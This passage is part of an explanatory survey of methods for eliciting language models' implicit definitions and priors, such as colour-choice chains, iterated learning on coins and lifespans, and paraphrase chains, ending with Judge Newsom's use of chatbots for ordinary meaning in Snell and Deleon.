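| Grass | 1.00 (6.3) | 0.99 (5.9) | 0.98 (5.5) | 0.99 (6.5) |
| Eggshell | 0.98 (3.7) | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.96 (5.7) | 0.87 (3.6) |
| Lavender | 1.00 (5.4) | 0.87 (3.8) | 0.81 (5.8) | 0.97 (3.6) |
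| Average | 0.96 (7.2) | 0.96 (5.0) | 0.91 (4.8) | 0.95 (6.6) |

All of these results are far from the human answers. A distance of 1 means no overlap, and even the best method for each word left a distance between 0.80 and 0.98. If people and GPT-4 each spread their colours evenly over the same number of boxes, a distance of 0.80 would mean that they shared 36% of the boxes, and 0.98 would mean 4%. Zhu and colleagues give the formula for $H^2$ but don't specify whether their table lists $H$ or $H^2$. If it lists $H^2$, the shares would be 20% and 2%.

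The choice chain came closest to people for four of the six words. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two chain methods clearly beat the other two, but the averages support this only for the choice chain. Gibbs sampling was hardly closer to people than asking for a code, and it did worse than the yes-or-no questions on the most probable colour.

The Hellinger distance between GPT-4's colours and people's can be large even when GPT-4's answers are sensible, partly because narrow answers increase it. If GPT-4 always gave the same sensible yellow for lemon, in a box where people put 5% of their probability, its distance from people would be 0.88. Small samples also increase the distance. Suppose people's colours were spread evenly over 200 boxes, and the researcher simply counted the colours in each box. A sample of 150 and another of 500 from that distribution would be about 0.59 apart.

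GPT-4 looks much more like people on a less strict measure, correlation. Mukherjee and colleagues had it rate how well each of their 71 colours fit each concept, from 0 to 1. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's, while two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93. A model can score well on correlation by ranking colours roughly as people do, even if it spreads its probability very differently. GPT-4 seems to have known which colours go with a word, but the four methods did not turn that knowledge into a human-like spread of answers.

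### Close to people or true to the model

Zhu and colleagues set out to recover GPT-4's own distribution, but they graded the methods by how closely the results matched people's. If GPT-4 really did associate "eggshell" with brown, a method that correctly recovered that association would get a poor grade.

A method that misrepresents the model can also get a low distance. The model that always gives the same lemon yellow has a distance of 0.88. If the method adds noise that spreads the answers evenly over that box and nine neighbouring ones, each with 5% of people's probability, the distance falls to 0.54, even though the noise comes from the method and not from the model. The choice chain starts at a random colour and keeps receiving random proposals, so part of its lead could come from such noise.

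The methods also gave different results. Asking for a code, the choice chain and Gibbs sampling would all lead to the same distribution if GPT-4 met their assumptions. But for "lemon", the most probable colour was 13.5 from people's when GPT-4 wrote the code and 3.2 when it chose between colours, so the two colours must be at least 10.3 apart. Some of the assumptions must therefore be false, but we can't tell which from the distances to people's colours.

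People aren't consistent across methods either. Harrison and colleagues tried both the choice chain and the sliders with people, and other participants rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider colours got clearly higher ratings, whereas GPT-4's colours were closest to people's when it made choices. This may be because a person can see the colour change along the slider, while GPT-4 has to come up with a number.

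It's therefore safest to treat each result as GPT-4's implicit definition under one kind of question. A designer who wants to know which code GPT-4 will write for "lemon" should ask it for codes, and someone who wants it to choose between two colours should use the choice chain. To call either result the model's representation of the word, we would need to test it on behaviour that the method didn't use.

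### Testing a chain against the model itself

A year later, the same researchers ran such a test on risk preferences. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. They also asked the model directly for the most it would pay to play each gamble. The chain showed finer gradations in the model's preferences than the stated prices did.

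To find out whether either picture matched something inside Gemma, the researchers looked for a direction in its internal numbers that predicted each picture's preferences, then added that direction while the model worked. Both directions made Gemma more or less willing to gamble, depending on the sign. Both also changed how risky it rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping, and the direction from the choice chain had the larger effect on these ratings.

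This is better evidence than closeness to people, because the preferences from the chain helped the researchers change behaviour that the chain hadn't measured. This result doesn't show that the stated prices were wrong, since their direction worked too. Nobody has reported a comparable test for the colours.

### From colour codes to pictures

GPT-4 received colours only as numbers, but Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) showed newer models pictures in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*. Their method changes one number at a time, as Gibbs sampling does. But the model chooses between the old picture and the new one, as in the choice chain, so it never has to write a number.

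The first test of the method was on colour, using Qwen3-VL 235B and the original six words plus "sunset" and "cloud". After ten chains of 2,000 steps per word, the centre of every distribution was a colour one would expect, such as yellow for "lemon", light purple for "lavender" and dark reddish brown for "chocolate". These colours are more convincing than GPT-4's, but the chains were longer and the model and method were different, so the improvement could have several causes. Getting the centre right is also much easier than matching the spread of people's answers.

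Some newer models get even the centre wrong. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), which covers models that match pictures with text, reports yellow for "banana" but blue for "apple". The same blue came up for "toad" and "axolotl", so it was apparently a default answer, like GPT-J's definitions about group membership.

Cherep and colleagues used an image generator with ten sliders for features such as smiling or glasses, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL which of two faces looked more "intelligent", "trustworthy" and so on. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the median for the glasses slider on "intelligent" was between 0.74 and 0.85 in all four models. All four also scored below 0.5 on a slider labelled "East Asian" for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". A program had labelled the sliders, and the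 images came from a single generator, so these results reflect both the models and the generator.

When asked directly to rate single pictures or compare pictures that differed in one slider, the models showed weaker preferences than in the chain. Cherep and colleagues found larger disagreements where the sliders interacted, which fits their view that the chain captures combinations that isolated questions miss. They also acknowledge that a concentrated distribution can be wrong.

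Many of the chains hadn't settled. For judgments of art, $\hat R$ was above 1.5 for 58% of Gemini's results and 50% of Qwen's, but for none of Claude's or GPT-5.4's. Gemini and Qwen typically accepted only 7% or 8% of the proposed pictures, perhaps because they had firmer preferences. Chains that move this rarely can get stuck, so 2,000 steps may be too few.

### Chains for tone and for sets of answers

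Chains can also work entirely in words. In *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) alternated between having participants name the tone of a sentence and having them write a new sentence in that tone. GPT-4 called 25% of its sentences "excited", while people's most common tone, "grateful", made up 4% of theirs. The entropy of the tones was 3.10 bits for GPT-4 and 5.48 for people, equivalent to using about 9 and 45 tones equally often. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the human chains passed through 955 people and GPT-4's through a single model.

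Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, found similarly narrow answers without using a chain. They asked OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o which of ten words best went with a colour, and compared the answers with a survey of over 12,000 people in Japan. GPT-4o was the best at picking the word people chose most often, but the GPT-4 models spread their answers over fewer words than GPT-3 did. They used temperature zero, which narrows the answers by itself.

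Choi and colleagues applied Gibbs sampling to factual claims, which can be checked against a right answer. They had a model repeatedly revise its true-or-false verdicts on 64 claims, one at a time, with its other verdicts in the prompt. On claims about the answers to school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 89% of the time, compared with 79% when it went through the claims once in random order. The gain on a set of common misconceptions was smaller, from 72% to 74%.

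## Repeated guessing and the priors it seems to reveal

A chain can also alternate between guesses and evidence. Suppose a program gives a model a man's current age, 52, and prompts it to predict his age at death. If the model predicts 80, the program picks a random age between 1 and 80, say 23, and repeats the prompt with that age. The new prediction sets the upper limit for the next random age, and the loop continues. After enough rounds, the starting age should no longer affect the predictions, and they should show how long the model expects men to live when given no other information about them.

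Psychologists call such a loop iterated learning. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from what the previous one said. The loop is supposed to reveal the learner's prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it sees any evidence. An implicit definition is also a kind of prior, in which the possible answers are meanings.

### Why the guesses should converge on the prior

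Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where the loop ends if the learner follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $h$ is a guess, $d$ is the data, $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data if the guess is right, and $P(h \mid d)$ is the posterior. The learner must also sample its answers from the posterior, so a guess with a posterior probability of 30% is its answer 30% of the time.

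Suppose the guesses in one round already follow the prior. The data drawn from them then have their overall probability $P(d)$, and the probability of guess $h$ in the next round is

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The first step is Bayes' rule with $P(d)$ moved to the other side. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to one. Another round therefore leaves the prior unchanged. As with the colour chains, the guesses approach the prior from any starting point, as long as a chain can get from any guess to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The loop is Gibbs sampling, with the guess and the data as the two unknowns.

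Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, but two senses of "crane" can illustrate it too. Suppose every learner gives the bird a prior probability of 60% and the machine 40%. Each learner hears one sentence, chooses a sense, and says a sentence to the next learner. Half of all sentences fit both senses equally well. The other half point to one sense, but 5% of those point to the sense the speaker did not choose. If the first learner chooses the machine, the second chooses the bird with a probability of 36%, the third with 50% and the fourth with 56%. If the first learner chooses the bird, the probabilities of choosing the bird are 76%, 66% and 63%. Both series approach 60%, the prior probability of the bird.

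The outcome is very different if learners always choose the more probable sense instead of sampling. The chain ends up at the bird sense 95% of the time for every prior between 50% and 95%. How often it ends up there depends only on how many sentences are ambiguous or misleading.

Chains can also get stuck. If no sentence were ambiguous or misleading, each learner would copy the one before, and the first learner's choice would last forever. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state that a chain never leaves.

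Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a learner quicker to adopt one guess than another, which can include limits on memory, so a prior isn't necessarily a belief even when the proof applies.

### GPT-4's guesses about lifespans, coins and genes

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran these loops with GPT-4, using 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. A program drew the new data between rounds. They assumed GPT-4 answers roughly as a Bayesian learner would. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), other researchers proved in 2024 that the convergence result carries over to language models, but only if that assumption holds.

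The lifespan chains settled after about two rounds. The most common answer matched the one from earlier chains with people, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the two by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. They also tried five other quantities, such as baking times for cakes. GPT-4 estimated the reigns of pharaohs more realistically than people, who tend to overestimate them because they think of modern lifespans.

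For coins, the program gave GPT-4 the results of ten flips and asked it to predict the number of heads in another 100. If GPT-4 answered 70, the program simulated ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The chains started from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. By the last round, most answers were close to 0 or 100. If these answers reflected GPT-4's prior, it would be that nearly every coin lands almost always heads or almost always tails, which would be strange to learn from text.

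Zhu and Griffiths considered this a match with human priors, but the human chains they used for comparison were about words. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) taught people two invented names for the same object, and each person's choices between the names became the next person's lessons. By the fourth round, every object had only one name left. Reali and Griffiths also ran ten chains in which people watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more. Unlike GPT-4's coin chains, nine of these ten moved towards an even split, although all ten had started with nine out of ten flips on the same side.

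The third task was about cause and effect. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had one with it. From its answers, the program took the strength of the background causes, $w_0$, and of the protein, $w_1$. If the protein can only switch the gene on, a fragment exposed to it has an active gene with probability

$$1 - (1 - w_0)(1 - w_1)$$

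With strengths of 0.3 and 0.7, the probability that an exposed fragment has an active gene is 0.79, so about 13 of the 16 exposed fragments would have one in the next round. These chains took seven or eight rounds to settle.

Zhu and Griffiths checked the recovered prior against other answers only on this task. They asked GPT-4 about new cases with different numbers of fragments and tried to predict its judgments with Bayes' rule. Using the recovered prior helped only a little. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments with the recovered prior and 0.85 with a flat one, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller error.

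They also used chains for forecasts, which language models often decline to make when asked directly. They gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI, and it predicted when superhuman AI would follow. The program then drew a new year for human-level AI between 2024 and that prediction. The median forecast for superhuman AI was 2042.

### How a coin chain produces a false prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, proposed a simpler explanation for the coin results. The proof requires the model to sample from its posterior, but a model that sees seven heads in ten flips may just answer 70 every time, especially since the prompt tells it to give its prediction as a single value. Even without a prior about which coins are common, such a model produces chains that end at all heads or all tails.

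Let $x_t$ be the number of heads among the ten flips in round $t$. The model reports the proportion it saw, and the program flips a coin with that probability of heads:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(10, \frac{x_t}{10}\right)$$

If all ten flips are heads, the model predicts 100 heads out of 100, so the next ten flips are all heads too, and the chain stays there. The same happens at zero heads. If the chain starts anywhere in between, chance eventually takes it to one of these two ends.

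The share of chains at each end follows from the average. Ten flips of a coin with probability $x_t/10$ produce $x_t$ heads on average, so the average over many chains never changes. If all chains start with 7 heads, the average must still be 7 when every chain has reached an end. If $q$ is the share that ends at all heads, then

$$10q + 0\,(1-q) = 7, \qquad q = 0.7$$

So 70% of chains end at all heads and 30% at all tails, whatever the model's prior about coins. In general, the share of chains that end at all heads equals the proportion of heads at the start.

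The table shows chains that start from 7 heads. The last column gives the average for a different model, which has a flat prior over all possible coins and samples from its posterior.

| Round | Proportions: all heads | Proportions: all tails | Proportions: average heads | Sampling: average heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3% | under 0.1% | 7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 31% | 3% | 7 | 5.8 |
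| 12 | 54% | 15% | 7 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 70% | 30% | 7 | 5.0 |

By round 12, where Zhu and Griffiths stopped, about two thirds of the chains have reached either 0% or 100% heads. If equal numbers of chains start from coins with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of heads, the same number reach each end on average. A model that only reports proportions would therefore produce the same U-shaped result as GPT-4.

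A model that does have a prior can also give a misleading result if it always reports its best estimate. Reali and Griffiths show that such a chain behaves like genetic drift, the random changes in how common a gene is in a small population. For a learner with a flat prior who sees ten coin flips per round, Reali and Griffiths' approximation gives a distribution that peaks in the middle, so the chain would suggest a preference for fair coins that the learner doesn't have. People seem to behave more like learners who sample than learners who report their best estimate. In the word experiment, a model of learners who sample gave the participants' next choices a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.30 for a model of learners who report their best estimate.

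### Varying the starting point

The starting point of a chain eventually stops affecting its values if each step is a sample, but not if each step is a reported proportion. Cui and Yu used this difference as a test by starting coin chains from different numbers of heads between 0 and 10 and comparing where they ended. They tested six models at temperature 1, but not GPT-4.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
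|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | at either extreme | yes |
| GPT-4o | at all heads | no |
| Gemma 2 2B | towards all tails | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | around half heads | no |
| Claude 3 Haiku | around half heads | no |
| Llama 3.1 70B | mostly at low numbers of heads | no |

As the derivation predicts, the share of GPT-4o mini's chains that ended at all heads rose in line with the starting number. The two Claude models behaved like the people in the coin experiment.

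GPT-4o technically passes the test, but its result still isn't a prior. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could leave all tails. It still couldn't leave all heads, so every chain eventually ended there. They attribute this to the repeated prompting rather than to a belief that coins always land heads.

For lifespans, the starting age made no difference for any of the six models, and Cui and Yu concluded that the models were sampling. But a model that never samples could also pass this test. Suppose it always answers 78 for a man under 70 and 88 for anyone older. Because the program draws the ages at random, 87% of the answers will eventually be 78 and 13% will be 88, whatever the first age was. All of this variation comes from the program, even though it looks like uncertainty about lifespans. GPT-4's forecasts have the same weakness. A model that always put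 superhuman AI ten years after human-level AI would produce an average date of 2044 without any estimate of when either will happen.

A model that samples from its posterior can still fail the test. The prior that best explained people's word choices in Reali and Griffiths's experiment strongly favours extreme proportions. If a model that samples had this prior for coins, its chains would soon reach the extremes, but the effect of the starting point on their average would take more than 130 rounds to halve. Unless the chains were very long, GPT-4o mini's results could also fit such a model.

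Asking one question many times is more informative. If a model samples the coin's chance of heads from its posterior, its answers after 7 heads in 10 flips should typically vary by 13 or 14 percentage points either way, with either the flat prior or the extreme one. After 70 heads in 100 flips, they should vary by about 5 points. A model that answers 70% nearly every time in both cases isn't sampling from its posterior. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a related procedure for studying whether a model's answers behave like Bayesian predictions, in which the model answers the same question many times in sequence.

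### Slow chains and contradictory answers

Chains can take far longer than 12 rounds to stop depending on their starting text. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied models such as BERT, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They took a text, blanked out a random token, had the model fill it in, and repeated this thousands of times. Some chains kept producing one kind of text for hundreds or thousands of steps before switching to another. In an extreme case, a text of 100 tokens that already contained 90 exclamation marks tended to gain more.

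Temperature made a big difference. Sana and colleagues started pairs of chains from unrelated texts, linked their random draws, and counted the steps until both chains had the same text. The change from pairs that didn't meet within 10,000 steps to pairs that met quickly came at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, and longer texts needed higher temperatures. They also proved a lower limit for the time a chain needs. Suppose that, in some group of texts, every token that holds the text in the group outscores any token that would take it out by at least $\Delta$. If the group has no more than half of the total probability in the long run, the time is at least proportional to

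$$e^{\Delta/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If $\Delta$ is 5, this factor is about 148 at temperature 1 and 22,000 at temperature 0.5. Someone who lowers the temperature to get a model's favourite answer may therefore get an answer that depends mostly on the first prompt.

The same study casts doubt on whether there is always a single prior to find. Sana and colleagues replaced two tokens of a text, one after the other, and used the model's probabilities to calculate how much more likely the new text was than the old. If the probabilities all came from one distribution, the order of the replacements wouldn't matter. In five masked models, the results for the two orders typically differed by a factor of about two. GPT-2 showed no difference, because a model that writes from left to right gives every complete text a single probability. But each round of a chain is a separate prompt, so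 a chain with any model can end in the kind of compromise that Choi and colleagues describe.

Choi and colleagues also tried to avoid the need for sampling. A program picks a random price between $0 and $100 for a bet that pays $100 if a new answer is more plausible than the current one. A model that considers the new answer twice as plausible should pay any price below $67, so it will accept the new answer two thirds of the time even if its decision at each price is completely predictable. In practice, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to accept and refuse at random. A larger model that reasoned before answering did somewhat better.

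Sometimes a chain isn't necessary at all. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked questions that contained no evidence and read the prior from the token probabilities. They showed small models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet each string had been shifted. No answer is better than any other, so a model's probabilities show only its preferences. For each possible answer $k$, they estimated a number that is almost the same as this average over $m$ strings:

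$$u_k \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \frac{P_i(k)}{P_i(K)}$$

Here $P_i(k)$ is the probability of answer $k$ for string $i$, and $K$ is a reference answer. Converting these numbers back into probabilities gives the prior. Gemma 3 4B strongly favored one shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher shifts letters by three.

Cheng and colleagues don't assume that the models use Bayes' rule. A definition prompt works much like their random strings because it gives no evidence about the word's sense, so repeated answers to it are enough. A chain would mainly add assumptions.

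### Texts that pass through fifty rewrites

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six language models pass texts along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. Each model received a text written by a person and passed its own version to a fresh copy of itself, and so on for 50 rewrites. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers used 20 starting texts, ran five chains for each, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

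They deliberately avoided the assumption that language models have priors. Instead, they looked for attractors, values towards which texts move from many different starting points. If $y_0$ is a property of the first text and $y_{50}$ is the same property after 50 rewrites, they fitted the line

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

An attractor is a value that another 50 rewrites would leave unchanged, so its position $y^*$ must satisfy $y^* = I + s\,y^*$. This gives

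$$y^* = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1 - s$$

The strength measures how much 50 rewrites shrink a text's distance from the attractor, as a share of the original distance. Positivity, for example, runs from −1 to 1. If $I$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would end up at 0.3 on average, so its distance from the attractor would shrink from 1 to 0.2.

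More open instructions led to stronger attractors. They were strongest when the model continued the text, weaker when it took inspiration from it, and weakest when it rephrased it. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors, and most texts quickly lost nearly all their toxicity. In tests with Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuing, perhaps because continuing already gave the model so much freedom.

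The first rewrite often predicted later ones poorly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine rewrites Llama's were much less toxic. A model that preserves a definition's meaning in one paraphrase may still lose it over a long chain of them.

The formula describes a single attractor, which doesn't always fit the data. For both Llama 3 models, the texts split into two groups by positivity, and a point between the groups may describe very few of them. In the coin chains, for a model that reports proportions, the average number of heads at the end equals the number at the start, so $s$ is 1 and the strength is zero, even though every chain ends at one of two points. Repeated rewriting can also lead to a cycle instead of a fixed point, as *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports for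 successive paraphrases.

### From a word to its definition and back

The same idea could apply to definitions. A program would give the model a word and ask for a definition that doesn't contain it. In a new conversation, the program would give the model only the definition and ask it to guess the word. The guess would then be the next word to define.

If the definitions and the guesses came from one consistent distribution over pairs of words and definitions, this loop would be Gibbs sampling too. But the longer it ran, the less its results would depend on the first word. Suppose the definition of "crane" leads to the guess "crane" 70% of the time, "heron" 20% and "hoist" 10%. The definitions of "heron" and "hoist" each lead back to the same word 90% of the time and to "crane" 10%. In the long run, the chain is at "heron" half of the time and at each of the other two words a quarter of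 the time, whichever word it started from.

The first few steps would be more useful. In this example, the model recognises "crane" from its own definition 70% of the time. The other 30% shows which senses it confuses with something else, and here it fails to recognise the bird twice as often as the machine. A researcher studying "crane" would learn more from many short chains starting at that word than from a single long one. Greedy decoding would be a bad choice, because the loop could get stuck on one word immediately or alternate forever between two, such as "sofa" and "couch".

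Recovering the word wouldn't prove that the definition is right. A model could define "crane" as a small hill and still guess "crane" from that definition if it made the same mistake in both directions. A second model could do the guessing, but then a wrong guess might be due to either model.

Nobody seems to have published a loop of this kind with a language model, although researchers have studied both halves separately. *Definition Modeling* (2016) trained networks to define a given word. *Does He Wink or Does He Nod?* (2021) tested whether models could match words to definitions and vice versa. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) covers the guessing half with Llama 3 70B.

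The closest experiment comes from chemistry. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), language models described a molecule in words and then tried to reconstruct it from the description. ChemDFM recovered the exact molecule 17% of the time, and LlaSMol 4%. An everyday word should be much easier to recover than a molecule, where a single wrong atom counts as a failure. But if models recovered words from their definitions at anything like these rates, most chains would move to a different word on the first step.

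## Judges who asked chatbots for ordinary meaning

When a contract or statute doesn't define a word, American judges often use its ordinary meaning, which is what everyday English speakers would take it to mean. To find that meaning, they look in dictionaries, rely on their own sense of the language, and occasionally use surveys or large text collections. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, also asked chatbots. He published his questions and the models' answers in two opinions, so anyone can check how well the answers support his conclusions.

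### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a child's injury led to a lawsuit, he wanted his insurer to defend him under a policy that covered "landscaping" but didn't define it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer on other grounds. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. The chatbots didn't affect the outcome and appear only in Judge Newsom's concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

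Newsom had started with dictionaries but found no single test for landscaping in them. A requirement that it be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and a requirement that it be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why.

A law clerk then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It described altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes". Its examples included paths, fences and water features. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but said that installing the trampoline would count as landscaping under a broad definition but not under a narrower one limited to plants.

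Newsom reports one answer per question from each model, which can't show whether ChatGPT would have answered yes 99 times in 100 or only 55. He later decided the general question was better, because a judge should use a chatbot like a dictionary and then apply the meaning to the facts without its help. But the general answers don't decide the case. Bard's examples of landscaping include building a retaining wall, which Snell had done, and don't include play equipment.

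Newsom also asked ChatGPT about "toboggan". Merriam-Webster lists a sled, a sharp decline and, chiefly in the South and Midland, a stocking cap. ChatGPT gave only the sled, much as other models leave out the less common senses of "bat". The omission could matter in a dispute over toboggans ordered by a shop in Alabama, since the shop might have meant caps.

### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

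In the second case, *United States v. Deleon*, a robber pointed a gun at a cashier but never touched him. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a victim was "physically restrained". The Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required it. Newsom agreed that those decisions required it but thought they were wrong.

He knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude. Both answers described limiting someone's movement by physical force or with a device such as handcuffs. When he asked Claude again, the wording changed, which worried him because a printed dictionary doesn't change its definitions within seconds. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, always in a new chat. A clerk also asked an OpenAI model once at temperature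 zero, hoping to get closer to its most probable answer, though that setting doesn't guarantee it.

The thirty answers varied in length, structure and examples, but Newsom found that they all seemed to require tangible force, either through bodily contact or some device. He came to see the variation as a virtue. If he asked people in the street what the phrase means, they would also use different words, and he would take what their answers had in common as the ordinary meaning.

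The answers in the appendix to his opinion only partly fit this comparison. All ten of Gemini's answers begin with the same sentence, which ten people in the street wouldn't do. This uniformity looks more like the narrowing that post-training often causes. The models also differ from one another in ways that ten answers from any one of them wouldn't reveal. Every answer from Claude and Gemini includes confining someone in a room or other space, but only one of GPT-4o's does. Four of Claude's ten answers include blocking someone's path, and none of the other models' answers do.

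Blocking someone's path doesn't have to involve touching them or using a device, so it doesn't fit the common core very well. But it can matter in court, since other appeals courts have upheld longer sentences for robbers who pointed or waved guns and also blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank.

None of the thirty answers mentions a gun or a threat. Gemini's opening sentence, which describes "another person or object" restricting someone's movement against their will, could even apply to the cashier. The definitions list typical cases of restraint, such as handcuffs and ropes, but Deleon's lawyers and the government were arguing about a borderline case. Newsom had to infer his reading from what the answers left out, though it may well be right.

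### Why a judge might ask a chatbot

Newsom's main argument is that judges who look for ordinary meaning want to know how people talk, and models are trained on hundreds of billions of words, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. Models can also use context to tell the flying bat from the baseball bat, and define whole phrases that dictionaries leave out.

He also argues that asking a chatbot costs little or nothing, while judges have neither the time nor the money to survey the public. He thinks chatbots leave judges less room to pick a convenient source. Judges already choose among dictionaries and rarely explain their choice, so a judge who publishes every question and answer would be more open than most. He recognises that models can invent facts, that people with little internet access may be underrepresented in the training data, and that lawyers could shop around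 for a helpful answer, so he wants chatbots to supplement dictionaries and the other usual tools, not replace them.

Newsom drew on *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 law review article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman. They used case studies to argue that models interpret contracts well enough to assist courts, and that the method is "good enough for many cases" where courts now use more expensive ones. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein disagree in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), arguing that models aren't always consistent and that even a consistent answer may not accurately measure what people understand by a word.

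Other supporters of the method have queried models many more times than Newsom did. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked whether "vehicle" includes objects such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard, and used a survey of over 2,800 English speakers as a benchmark. They consider the spread of replies more useful evidence than the model's top reply. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a more cautious law review note on Newsom's two opinions, describes widespread use as undesirable for now because of practical problems with the models, but recommends ways to do it well on the assumption that the practice will spread.

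The spread of answers can also matter legally. Colorado courts usually resolve ambiguity in an insurance policy in favour of the policyholder, according to *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). Suppose a model's answers split 60 to 40 in favour of the insurer's reading. A judge who went by the more common answer would side with the insurer, but one who took the split as a sign of ambiguity would side with the policyholder.

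### Repeating a question and rewording it

Asking a model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary by chance, but not whether they would change if the question were worded slightly differently. In *Snell*, Newsom recommended trying several prompts and reporting the range of results, but all thirty answers he collected in *Deleon* came from a single wording.

Let $p_w$ be the probability that a model answers "yes" when the question has wording $w$. If a researcher picks a wording at random and asks once, the variance of the result has two parts:

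$$\text{variance} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p_w(1-p_w)\big]}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(p_w)}_{\text{sensitivity to wording}}$$

Suppose half of all reasonable wordings get a yes 98% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. The sampling noise is 0.09 and the sensitivity to wording is 0.15. A judge who happened to choose a wording from the first half and asked it a hundred times would get about 98 yeses. The model would look almost certain, although the average over all wordings is only 59%.

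The judge could use the same number of calls to ask a hundred randomly chosen wordings once each, which would estimate the 59% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That wouldn't show how much of the variation came from the wording, so it makes sense to repeat at least some wordings too.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested only whether a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated. They took 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented, and had a model summarise the facts and both sides' best arguments using invented names. They then asked each of three other models 20 times which side should win each case.

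All calls used temperature zero. The researchers also fixed the seed for GPT-4o, set top-p to 1 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and set top-k to 1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These settings should have left nothing to chance. Even so, the models didn't always choose the same side:

| Model | Questions with at least one differing answer out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
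| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

OpenAI's o1, which had a fixed temperature of 1, was inconsistent on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

A case counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed, so these rates don't mean that Gemini split evenly between the two sides in half the cases. A model that picks the other side only 3.4% of the time has an even chance of doing so at least once in 20 calls. The models also wrote out a legal analysis before choosing a side, so a changed token early on could lead to a different argument. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposing answers found that they weighed the arguments differently, but found no unsound analysis. Short definitions of words may vary less than answers to these hard cases.

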